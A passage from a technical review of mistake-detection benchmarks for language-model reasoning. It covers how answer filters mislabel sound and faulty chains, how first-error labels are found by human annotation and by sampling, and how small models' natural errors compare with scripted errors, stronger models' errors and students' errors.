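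The 38.5% and the 14% measure different things. Huang and colleagues' 14% is *f*, the share of right answers that a checker rejects. Xu and colleagues' 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that are right, which is what the formula calculates. Xu and colleagues' counts also imply a value for *f*. The model gave about a million responses, and if nearly all of them had a marked answer, roughly 860,000 were right. The checker rejected 87,000 of those, or about 10%, so the two studies agree fairly well.

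The 7B model in *TinyV* is small by current standards, but it solved most of the problems, so more than a third of its answers marked wrong were actually right. These labels are more reliable when the generator fails often on the chosen problems, and a low parameter count doesn't guarantee that it will.

The form of the answers also strongly affects how often checkers reject right answers. Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of wrongful rejection was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the reference has an inequality. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

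*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in ways guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals. One checker rejected 25% of the rewritten fractions and 35% of the rewritten square roots. Another rejected half of the answers with changed white space. The rewrites were deliberately varied, so these rates don't measure how often a checker fails on what models actually write. But they do show that the choice of checker matters. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the audit, the best of four configurations accepted 95% of the rewrites and the worst accepted 54%.

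Software can also misgrade problems with whole-number answers, though these should be safer. Truong and colleagues reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions as graded on HELM, a public leaderboard for language models. They judged about 30 of them invalid, and in about 28 of those cases the grading was at fault. In one test, "15.0" didn't match "15". These are counts of questions, and the grading may fail on only some models' answers to a question, so *f* could be far below 28%.

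Rechecking the rejected answers would remove many of the sound chains. Huang and colleagues took answers that a rule-based checker hadn't accepted and gave them to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers. The model accepted 86% of the right answers among them, and 90% of the answers it accepted were right. The other 10% were wrong, so removing them from a benchmark would be a small loss of genuine error items.

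### What people found when they read the rejected chains

All of these studies check the answers. To find out whether a rejected chain contains a mistake, someone has to read it.

The most carefully checked chains are in BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of PaLM 2 reasoning chains that Tyen and colleagues built. People marked the first mistake in each chain, except in the Dyck language puzzles, where a program did most of the labelling. Tyen and colleagues report how many chains have a wrong answer and how many contain a mistake. They don't give a table showing how many have both, but the totals set limits on that number.

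In multistep arithmetic, 255 of the 300 chains have wrong answers but only 238 contain a marked mistake. Even if all 238 were among the wrong-answer chains, 17 wrong-answer chains would have no mistake. At the other extreme, none of the 62 chains without a mistake reached the right answer, and all 62 belong to the wrong-answer group. The same reasoning gives limits for the other puzzles:

| Puzzle | Wrong answer | Marked mistake | All chains | Wrong answer but no marked mistake |
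|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 255 | 266 | 300 | 0 to 34 (up to 13%) |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 255 | 260 | 300 | 0 to 40 (up to 16%) |
| Logical deduction | 255 | 294 | 300 | 0 to 6 (up to 2%) |
| Multistep arithmetic | 255 | 238 | 300 | 17 to 62 (7% to 24%) |
| Dyck languages (sampled) | 504 | 545 | 592 | 0 to 47 (up to 9%) |

Only the arithmetic puzzles prove that a wrong answer doesn't always mean wrong reasoning, but every original chain in that task also contained a faulty step. The example that Tyen and colleagues took from an earlier prompt had an incorrect first step, which PaLM 2 copied into every arithmetic chain. They removed this step before showing the chains to the annotators, so the 17 are free of mistakes only in the part that the annotators read.

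The copied step probably doesn't explain the 17 wrong answers. It was the same in all 300 chains, including the 45 that ended correctly. And if it had led PaLM 2 to make a calculation error later, the annotators could still have marked that error. The answers may have been counted as wrong because of their format, since Tyen and colleagues required an exact match, or most of the annotators may have missed a mistake. We can't tell which from the counts.

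A stronger generator, GPT-4, gave a much worse result. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) mainly studied errors that they had inserted themselves, but they also looked for similar errors that GPT-4 made naturally. From each of four sets of school problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K), they labelled 50 GPT-4 transcripts that they had identified as containing incorrect reasoning. They kept only 74 of these 200 as good examples of faulty reasoning.

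Yee and colleagues dropped the other 126 either because the question was ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer, or because GPT-4 had reached the right answer at some point but hadn't given it in the required form. They don't say how many fell into each group. A bad question also doesn't prove that the chain was sound, since a model can reason badly about it. The 63% that they dropped is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the share of sound chains among those 200.

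A figure that high can easily arise without carelessness in the first selection. By the formula, if GPT-4 made real mistakes on 3% of the problems, a filter that rejected slightly more than 5% of its sound chains would produce it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closest to testing a small model's failures. Other researchers had built a training set from supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers at random and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset recorded only one. In other cases, the checker had rejected a correct answer written in an equivalent form.

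They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all the valid answers it could find for each problem, a rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong answers with the longer list, and GPT-5 checked any answers still marked wrong. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Incomplete reference answers affected 9.0% of the original set.

If the true rate were 16.4%, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers, as Zhu and Kang's did, only about once in a hundred tries. They may have been unlucky, or the cleaning may have missed some right answers. Either way, a substantial share of this small model's supposed errors were right answers. Zhu and Kang argue that earlier studies found training on answers labelled wrong surprisingly harmless partly because many of those answers were right.

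The problem is sometimes smaller. Zheng and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the cases in ProcessBench had a wrong answer and no faulty step. Because the rate varies so much between datasets, each benchmark built with an answer filter needs its own check.

### How many chains does someone have to read?

If a researcher reads 100 randomly chosen error items and finds a real mistake in every one, the collection may still contain items whose reasoning is sound. If 3% of the items were sound, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the items are sound. Zhu and Kang use the same calculation for their cleaning process's GPT-5 judge, which made no mistakes in a final sample of 100.

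A handy approximation for a sample of *n* chains with no sound ones is 3/*n*:

| Chains read, with no sound one found | The sound share could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

Finding a single sound chain among 100 raises the limit to 4.7%.

Whether 3% is low enough depends on how well the judges do. If 3% of the items labelled as errors contain sound reasoning, a judge that is never wrong will call those items correct and get a detection rate of 97%. That hardly matters when two judges score 50% and 70%, but it makes a difference of a point or two between judges near the top impossible to interpret.

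A single sample from a whole benchmark can also miss a small group with a high error rate. MWP-MISTAKE has 15 combinations of problem source and small model, and their error rates surely differ. A random sample of 100 from its 1,216 small-model chains would include, on average, one of Llama-2's 12 JEEBENCH failures. It would be better to read that group in full and sample the large groups separately, with extra attention to any generator that solves most of the problems.

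Several chains for the same problem shouldn't count as independent evidence. A wrong reference answer can cause sound solutions by all three small models to be counted as error items. Mistakes by checking software also cluster by problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same problem, though they note that the problem's difficulty may explain part of it. A sample with one chain per problem avoids this clustering.

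The calculation also assumes that the reader is always right. A reader who knows that the filter rejected an answer may keep looking until something seems wrong, and so confirm the label too readily. Mixing in chains with accepted answers, without saying which are which, would reduce that risk.

Reading 300 chains is manageable for school problems. At the rate Pandit and colleagues report for Olympiad-level solutions, it would take over 750 hours and use up most of the time saved by an answer filter.

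## What does a filter on final answers leave out?

A filter on final answers drops every faulty chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer, and it doesn't record which step is wrong in the chains it keeps. Measuring these losses requires people to read solutions step by step, as they did for the 3,400 mathematical solutions in ProcessBench.

### Faulty chains with right answers

Zheng and colleagues took the problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The researchers then used a Qwen model to compare the final answers with the reference answers, so that they could pick equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

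The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an exam before they started. They marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. Even these experts hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed.

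About 30% of the solutions dropped out along the way, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues also removed the rare solutions that had a wrong answer but no marked mistake. Half of the 3,400 solutions that remain have the right answer, and many of those contain a mistake:

| Source | Right-answer chains | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
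| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

An answer filter would miss all 521 of these faulty chains. The GSM8K figure is based on only seven chains, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 7%. The discarded solutions add some uncertainty to every row, since annotators presumably disagreed most often over debatable flaws.

How much this costs depends on how often the generator succeeds. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 Omni-MATH problems right. Its 500 wrong-answer chains are faulty, and so are about 259 of the others. The filter finds 500 of the 759 faulty chains and misses 34%. The same calculation for other success rates gives these shares of missed faulty chains:

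| Right answers | GSM8K | MATH | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 34% |
| 90% | 24% | 63% | 82% |

The table assumes that ProcessBench's rates hold for any generator. This is a simplification, but Zheng and colleagues found no model with a notably higher rate than the others. On this assumption, a weak generator has an advantage here too, because most of its faulty chains end in wrong answers and the filter catches them.

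The filter systematically drops chains whose mistakes don't change the final answer, so a benchmark built with it will contain few unproved claims that happen to be true, even if the generator makes many of them.

### Why the rate rises with difficulty

Weaker generators can't explain the rise, because Zheng and colleagues left the less accurate models out of the two hardest sources. Longer solutions explain only a little of it. Solutions average about five steps in GSM8K and about eight in Omni-MATH. If each step carried the same risk of a harmless mistake, the extra steps would raise the rate from 3.5% to about 5.5%, far below 52%.

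Lucky answers probably explain more. If 5% of faulty chains reach the right answer by luck, a model that reasons soundly on 90 of 100 problems will produce 90 sound right answers and an average of 0.5 lucky ones, so fewer than 1% of its right answers come from faulty chains. If it reasons soundly on only 10 of 100 harder problems, it will produce 10 sound right answers and an average of 4.5 lucky ones, so 31% come from faulty chains. The share rises because sound solutions are rarer, even though each faulty chain is no more likely to reach the right answer.

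The problems also differ in what they require. In a grade-school problem, nearly every calculation feeds into the final number, so a calculation error usually makes that number wrong. A harder problem may require finding all the functions that satisfy an equation. A model can guess the right function from a small case and skip the proof that there are no others. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as a mistake if the solution's validity depends on it.

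Zheng and colleagues report the pattern without testing these explanations, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### How a faulty chain reaches the right answer

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution of this kind. The problem asks for all pairs of functions *f* and *g* that satisfy a certain equation for every positive integer *n*. The model tries two pairs, and both fail at *n* = 1. It then tries *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1, without saying where this pair came from. The pair works at *n* = 1, and the model declares it a solution for every *n*. Finally, the model uses a miscalculated formula to "prove" that there is no other solution, though its answer is correct.

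The solution came from a 4-billion-parameter model that other training had rewarded only for right final answers. Mang and colleagues had four annotators study its right-answer solutions to competition problems, and they sorted the flaws into six kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Divides by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0, but *x* is 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
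| Generalising from a few cases | Tests *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then states a true rule for all *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes *x* = 1003 after some confused steps | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which it is | 18 |
| Error with no effect | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|*x*\| | 15 |

More than half of these (73 of 131) are claims the model didn't justify but that turned out to be true: the unchecked conditions, hasty generalisations and unproved assumptions. Outright errors that cancelled out or made no difference are less common.

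Some miracle steps may occur because the model remembers the answer from training and jumps to it when its own derivation fails. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. Sixty-four random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time in one of the competitions, where answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999.

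Stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had found the right answer only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers to these questions, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. They chose the questions to provoke such solutions, so these rates aren't typical.

A model can more easily reach a correct answer despite faulty reasoning when the question supplies answer options. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models the same 300 GSM8K problems in several formats and had people check the reasoning (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*). In one format, the question proposed an answer and the model had to reply "True" or "False". When "True" was correct, Gemma 7B chose it 98% of the time, but its reasoning was right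 only 57% of the time, so at least 42% of its correct replies came with faulty reasoning. When "False" was correct, Gemma got only 10% right, so it seems to have replied "True" to almost everything.

Luck helped Gemma much less when there were five options. When the correct option was one of the specific numbers offered, Gemma chose correctly 67% of the time and reasoned correctly 61% of the time. Song and colleagues also saw that models rarely, but sometimes, calculated a slightly wrong number and still picked the right option. Because faulty reasoning can lead to the right option in these ways, the filter probably dropped some faulty chains from MWP-MISTAKE's multiple-choice sources.

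A model can also make a mistake and correct it later, as PaLM 2 did when it dropped the word "hypochlorite" and then put it back. In BIG-Bench Mistake, at least 39 of the 45 logical deduction chains that reach the right answer contain a marked mistake.

All of these rates depend on what the annotators count as a mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for omitted steps as well as logical, conceptual and calculation errors, but let their annotators ignore minor slips that didn't affect the answer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two grading policies that treat gaps differently. The policy for Olympiad solutions treats the omission of a nontrivial argument as a substantial error even when the final answer is right. The other accepts an expert's sketch, and treats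 a gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a plausible route to it. Many of the unjustified but true claims in the table would count as mistakes under the first policy but not the second.

### What happens to the "correct" chains

The easy way to get correct reasoning chains for a benchmark is to keep the generator's solutions that reach the right final answer. This does little harm on grade-school problems, but it can make the scores meaningless on hard ones.

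Suppose a benchmark uses wrong-answer chains from Omni-MATH as its faulty items and right-answer chains as its correct ones. A perfect judge will flag every faulty item, but it will also flag the 52% of "correct" items that contain a faulty step, which will count as false alarms. Its balanced F1 will be 65%, while a judge that only checks the final answer will score 100%.

MWP-MISTAKE avoids this problem because it doesn't take its correct chains from the small models. Alazraki and colleagues did use Llama models' right answers, but most of those came from school problems, where ProcessBench suggests the effect is small.

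### Why annotators stop at the first error

One ProcessBench problem asks for an angle *n* between 0° and 180° such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B begins correctly. It notes that cosine repeats every 360° and reduces 568° to 208°. In the third step it claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and so replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°). The fourth step correctly turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, but by then the number is already wrong. (The right answer is 152.)

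Annotators could disagree about the fourth step, as they could about the later steps in the Janet chain, so Zheng and colleagues asked them to mark only the third, which leaves later mistakes unrecorded. If a chain contains a second, unrelated error, a judge that misses the first and correctly identifies the second gets no credit.

The label also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Some generators broke their solutions into many fragments and others wrote long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had a Qwen model put in new ones. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed in the process.

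Even with reference solutions in hand, the experts often disagreed. These are the shares of the finished benchmark's solutions on which the first three annotators gave the same result:

| Source | Chains with a faulty step | Chains without one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67% | 96% |
| MATH | 59% | 92% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 85% |
| Omni-MATH | 48% | 80% |

The true agreement rate was lower, because the table leaves out the solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded. With those included, the first three annotators agreed on roughly 46% of the solutions they read.

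Part of the gap between the columns comes from the task. Annotators who find no error in a chain all give the same answer, but those who find a nine-step chain faulty have nine possible locations to choose from. Five annotators might all consider a solution faulty but split two, two and one over the location, and the benchmark would then exclude a chain that everyone agreed was wrong. Agreement unsurprisingly falls on harder problems, where solutions are longer and it is less obvious whether a step needs more justification.

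Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help models much in locating errors. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, asked four recent models to find the first error in 600 items from another benchmark, PRMBench, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Each model's overall accuracy at finding it changed by only about one percentage point. The ProcessBench annotators had more information, since they saw a full reference solution as well as the answer.

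### A label for every step

Labeling every step is easier when the reasoning is about texts. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning chains from ten models that had to answer questions from supplied passages. They call a step faithful if the passages support every claim it introduces, either directly or through a valid deduction. This rule largely settles how to label a step that builds on an earlier error, a question that troubles mathematics annotators. If a step draws a conclusion from an invented fact, the passages don't support the conclusion, so the step is unfaithful too.

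Two of four annotators independently labelled each of the 2,044 steps in the 437 test chains, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Agreement on whether a step was faithful was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). Kappa was 0.75 for the type of error, such as contradicting a passage or attaching a fact to the wrong person.

Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so an answer filter would have missed about half of the faulty chains in this collection. That figure may not hold for ordinary chains, because Pham and colleagues chose test chains on which three model judges had disagreed. They also report that some chains with only faithful steps gave wrong answers, and the filter would have wrongly marked these as faulty.

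Training a model only on whether its answers are right may produce more of these chains. When Pham and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way, its answers improved, but another model's rating of its faithfulness fell from 68 to 64. The rating also fell slightly for an 8-billion-parameter model but rose slightly for one with 4 billion.

### Locating errors by sampling

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers use a model to find the first error by *sampling*. They take a reasoning chain that ended in a wrong answer and cut it after each step in turn. From each cut, a model finishes the solution several times, and they compare the results with the reference answer. If at least one continuation reaches the right answer, they count the step as correct. They label the first step from which every continuation fails as the error.

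With eight continuations per step, a ten-step chain needs 80. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a variant that uses binary search to reduce this number. It tests the middle of the chain first and then searches the half where the error should be, which takes at most four tests, or 32 continuations, for ten steps.

Sampling can mark an error later than it occurs. The faulty Janet chain starts with 3 + 4 = 6. If one of eight continuations from that step corrects the mistake and reaches $18, the method counts the step as correct. If no continuation recovers after the second step, 16 − 6 = 10, the method marks that step as the error, even though its subtraction is correct.

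Sampling can also place the error too early. If Mixtral again leaves out Gerald's eight months of saving in all eight continuations from "4 × 100 = 400", sampling will label that correct first step as the error.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compared labels from sampling, with eight continuations per step, to ProcessBench's human labels. It reported that 56% of the sampled labels were noisy when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the continuations and 52% when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Labels that placed the mistake too early were concentrated on problems the models rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake. Even on those problems, sampling often located the mistake only roughly.

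A bigger model doesn't fix this. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, tested seven models on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had labelled individual steps. Sampling labelled 61% to 67% of the steps correctly, and the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than one with 1.5 billion. Accuracy rose to 67% to 71% when a second model removed successful continuations that depended on explicitly correcting the step being tested. This helps with labels that come too late, but not with a correct step from which every continuation fails.

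Models recover from mistakes already in the chain far too often for a single correct answer to show that a step is right. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models name the first error in their own failed attempts and restart just before it. When the part they kept still contained an error, the models reached the right answer a little more than half as often as when it was free of errors.

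*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that steps with only a few successes are the least reliable, which suggests requiring more. But when Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained error detectors on sampled labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the detectors got worse as the required number rose. A stricter threshold presumably rejects many correct steps that are hard to continue from.

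Sampling also shares the filter's failure to catch faulty chains with right answers. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find mistakes in them, because it takes a right answer as evidence that the steps were right. The effect on trained detectors is large. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on the 521 ProcessBench chains that contain a mistake but reach the right answer. The copy trained on human labels found the wrong step in about 33% of them, compared with about 4% for the copy trained on a public set of sampled labels.

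It is hard to choose a model to continue a small model's failed solutions. The small model itself is a poor choice because the filter has selected problems it tends to get wrong, so it will often fail even from a correct step. A much stronger model will repair the mistakes the method is supposed to find. Ding and colleagues recommend matching the model to the problems, and estimate the match by how often the model solves each problem from scratch.

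Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the chains for which sampling and a separate model judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of their 860,000 chains. Detectors trained on this smaller set were clearly better at finding errors than those trained on all the sampled labels. The filter is less suited to building a test, though, because a model judge has already located the errors in the chains it keeps, so they are likely to be easier than the rest.

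## Are a small model's mistakes realistic?

Whether a small model's mistakes are realistic depends on whose mistakes they are meant to represent. They are more realistic than mistakes inserted by a script, because the model goes on to reason from them. They match stronger models' mistakes less well, because stronger models misread the question less often and overlook special cases more often. How closely they resemble pupils' mistakes is mostly unknown, because the available evidence covers multiple-choice answers, not worked solutions.

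### Compared with artificial errors

Two chains of reasoning that both go wrong at the third step show the main difference between scripted mistakes and a small model's own. A script altered the solution to the Gerald problem, while Qwen2-7B made its own mistake when looking for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°.

| Step | Gerald, altered by a rule | Cosine problem, the model's own mistake |
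|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 100 = 400 | Cosine repeats every 360° |
| 2 | 12 − 4 = 8 | cos 568° = cos 208° |
| 3 | 32 / 8 = 50 (wrong) | cos 208° = cos(−28°) (wrong) |
| 4 | 50 / 10 | cos(−28°) = cos 28° |

In the altered chain, no earlier step produces the 32, no later step uses the 400 from the first step, and the last step returns to the correct 50. Even a reader who can't solve the problem can see that the steps don't follow from one another. In the cosine chain, the fourth step follows from the third and carries the wrong number forward, so a judge can find the mistake only by knowing that the third step is false.

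Small models aren't always this consistent. In the donut problem, the model's own numbers give 19, but it wrote 23.

Yee and colleagues measured how much carrying an error forward matters to a model that has to continue from it. They took correct GPT-4 solutions, changed a number by 1, 2 or 3, deleted everything after the change and had GPT-4 finish the solution. Sometimes they changed a number that GPT-4 could look up earlier in the text. Sometimes they changed the result of a new calculation. And sometimes they changed both that result and its next appearance, so that the text already relied on the wrong number. These are the shares of solutions that still reached the right answer:

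| Problems | Miscopied number | Wrong result, once | Wrong result, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99% | 78% | 33% |
| ASDiv | 97% | 74% | 53% |
| SVAMP | 98% | 77% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79% | 26% |

These are recovery rates rather than detection rates, since GPT-4 can recover from an error without reporting it. They show that a single repetition makes a wrong number much harder for GPT-4 to recover from, and a rule that edits only one place leaves out that repetition.

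Having a model continue from an inserted error doesn't guarantee a consistent chain either. In one of Yee and colleagues' problems, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123. GPT-4 then gave Daisy $173, which follows from the wrong figure, but it used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum. It therefore added 100 + 125 + 173 and got $398 instead of $400.

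The types of mistake differ as well. Of the 74 natural GPT-4 errors left after quality filtering, only 7 were calculation errors that the model then carried forward, the type that Yee and colleagues had injected. Another 6 skipped intermediate steps, and the paper doesn't describe the other 61. Yee and colleagues call these results preliminary evidence that their injected errors also occur naturally. That is fair, but such errors made up only 9% of the sample, which is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. A test set made only of altered numbers would leave out most of what GPT-4 got wrong on these problems.

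### Evidence from code review

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on reviewing code that describes digital circuits. Some of the faulty code contained bugs that language models had made while writing it. The rest consisted of synthetic mutants, which are correct code with one small change, such as a swapped operator. Both kinds of bug affected the same designs, so the study compared them directly.

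The twelve models missed real bugs in 28 of 504 judgements (5.6%) and mutants in 9 of 504 (1.8%), and ten of the twelve missed more real bugs than mutants. One plausible explanation in the paper is that a mutant changes a single visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug is inside code written to look right. But all twelve models read the same 42 designs, so three bugs that nearly every model missed could account for most of the 28 misses.

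The gap would have looked much larger if the researchers hadn't checked the labels. Before they audited the simulations that decide whether a design is faulty, most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one of the generators. An answer filter that labels sound reasoning as faulty can also make models seem to miss more errors than they do.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the F1 score for reviewing code changes dropped from 0.847 to 0.066 on samples with only real bugs and no injected ones. The injected bugs were small (a median of five lines), followed familiar patterns and came one at a time. The real bugs had none of these properties. The ratio between the two scores is hard to interpret because F1 also depends on the share of faulty items, but scoring alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

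Injection can also leave traces unrelated to the error. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which uses security flaws inserted into existing code, lists as one of its limitations that a sudden change of style might reveal the flaw.

The code results are the opposite of those in MWP-MISTAKE, where most of the large judges caught the small models' mistakes more easily than the rule-made ones. Errors that a model makes naturally can therefore still be easy to detect.

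### Compared with stronger models

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), an early study of this question, tested several sizes of GPT-3 on puzzles simple enough for a program to check every step. Each puzzle gave facts such as "Fae is a cat", "every cat is a carnivore", "carnivores are not herbivorous" and "carnivores are mammals". The model had to decide whether a statement like "Fae is not herbivorous" was true and write out a proof. Most of the puzzles used false facts or invented words like "wumpus", so that the models couldn't rely on facts about animals from their training data.

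A model can go wrong in a proof by writing something that doesn't follow, such as "every carnivore is a cat", or by skipping a step. It can also write something true but unhelpful, such as "Fae is a mammal", and never return to the correct route. In the largest model's failed proofs, the first departure from the correct route was usually a true but unhelpful step. Smaller models were more likely to first go wrong with an invalid or skipped step.

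The result is now mainly of historical interest. Only the largest model did better than chance, so the result compares one model that could partly do the task with several that couldn't.

Even a tiny model's mistakes can have a pattern. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with roughly 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated school problems. It solved 99% of problems like those it had trained on. They then gave it harder problems and studied its failures with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes estimated whether the model was treating a quantity as needed and ready to calculate.

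The probe's reading matched the facts 98% to 99% of the time across all quantities, but only 40% to 61% for the first quantity that the model wrongly tried to calculate in a failed solution. In roughly half of these cases, the model's internal state already marked the quantity as ready to calculate when it wasn't. Ye and colleagues could also sometimes predict an unnecessary calculation before the model had written its first step.

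They conclude that many of the model's mistakes are systematic, and report that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made similar ones on these problems. A script that swaps numbers at random won't reproduce a planning fault like this, but a small model may, even if nobody knows the fault exists.

### 304,865 wrong solutions

The largest comparison of error types is MWPES-300K, a collection of 304,865 errors presented in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The errors come from about 1.1 million attempts, in which 15 models tried each problem in SVAMP, GSM8K, MATH and AQuA ten times, with some randomness in the output.

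They used an answer filter, and then GPT-4o removed correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "3 * 6" where the reference answer was 18. People read random samples of what remained and found that fewer than 1% were misclassified.

GPT-4o then described what was wrong with each solution, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into 39 types. A solution can be labeled with several types, and the published counts add up to about 1.4 million labels, or between four and five per wrong solution. The table gives the share of each model's labels for a few types. "Miscalculation" combines three of the 39 types, covering slips in algebra, in solving equations and in simplifying.

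| Model | All labels | Misunderstood the question | Miscalculation | Missed boundary cases | Irrelevant content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 13.6% | 12.9% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99,000 | 12.2% | 13.9% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 65,000 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91,000 | 11.9% | 19.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 58,000 | 10.3% | 11.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
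| o1-mini | 35,000 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 0% |

As models improve, misunderstandings of the question make up a smaller share of their errors and missed boundary cases a larger one. The share of miscalculations changes less, ranging from 9% to 19% of the labels across all 15 models, with no clear trend by size. This is close to the 9% that Yee and colleagues found for GPT-4, although the definitions differ.

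Part of the shift may come from the problems, since a strong model fails mostly on hard ones and Sun and colleagues found that error types depend heavily on the dataset. But o1-mini also has more boundary-case labels than GPT-3.5 in absolute terms (2,326 against 1,087), even though it made far fewer errors overall. A harder mix of failed problems wouldn't normally raise the count. One possible reason is that cruder mistakes prevent subtler ones, since a model that misreads the question may never get far enough to overlook a boundary case.

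The labels themselves may also be a reason. Llama-3.1-8B has no labels for misused trigonometric functions, while the much stronger 405B version has 1,435. The weaker model very likely misused some too, and GPT-4o probably described those errors in broader terms, or the clustering put them in another category. For most of the models, one of the most common error types is "lack of verification for final answer", which isn't a wrong step, so a judge has no error to locate.

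Sun and colleagues also had people check GPT-4o's descriptions on samples from each model and dataset. The descriptions were generally accurate, but less so for errors made by stronger models. The data are therefore least reliable for the models whose errors matter most to a benchmark of difficult mistakes.

Despite these reservations, it is plausible that a small model's failures generally include many misreadings and relatively few overlooked special cases. o1-mini came out in 2024, so today's best models may fail differently.

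### Compared with students

Singh and colleagues describe their six rules as "representative of actual student errors". They say the rules come from common mistakes in educational settings, but they don't compare the altered chains with students' written work.

The rules cover mistakes that pupils make, such as using the wrong number or leaving out a step, but the altered solutions are less convincing as imitations of a pupil's work. A pupil who writes 32 instead of 400 will presumably go on to divide 32 by 8 and get 4, but the rule-altered Gerald solution divides 32 by 8 and gets 50. Unlike a random number between 0 and 100, a pupil's wrong number also tends to have a cause, perhaps a misread sentence or a half-remembered method.

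A small model's mistakes are caused by something in the problem and in its training, but these causes may or may not resemble those behind a pupil's mistakes. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this with 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 50 students. About a quarter were in mathematics, and the others ranged from biology to reading comprehension. Each question had one correct and three wrong options, so a model that picked a wrong option at random would choose the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time.

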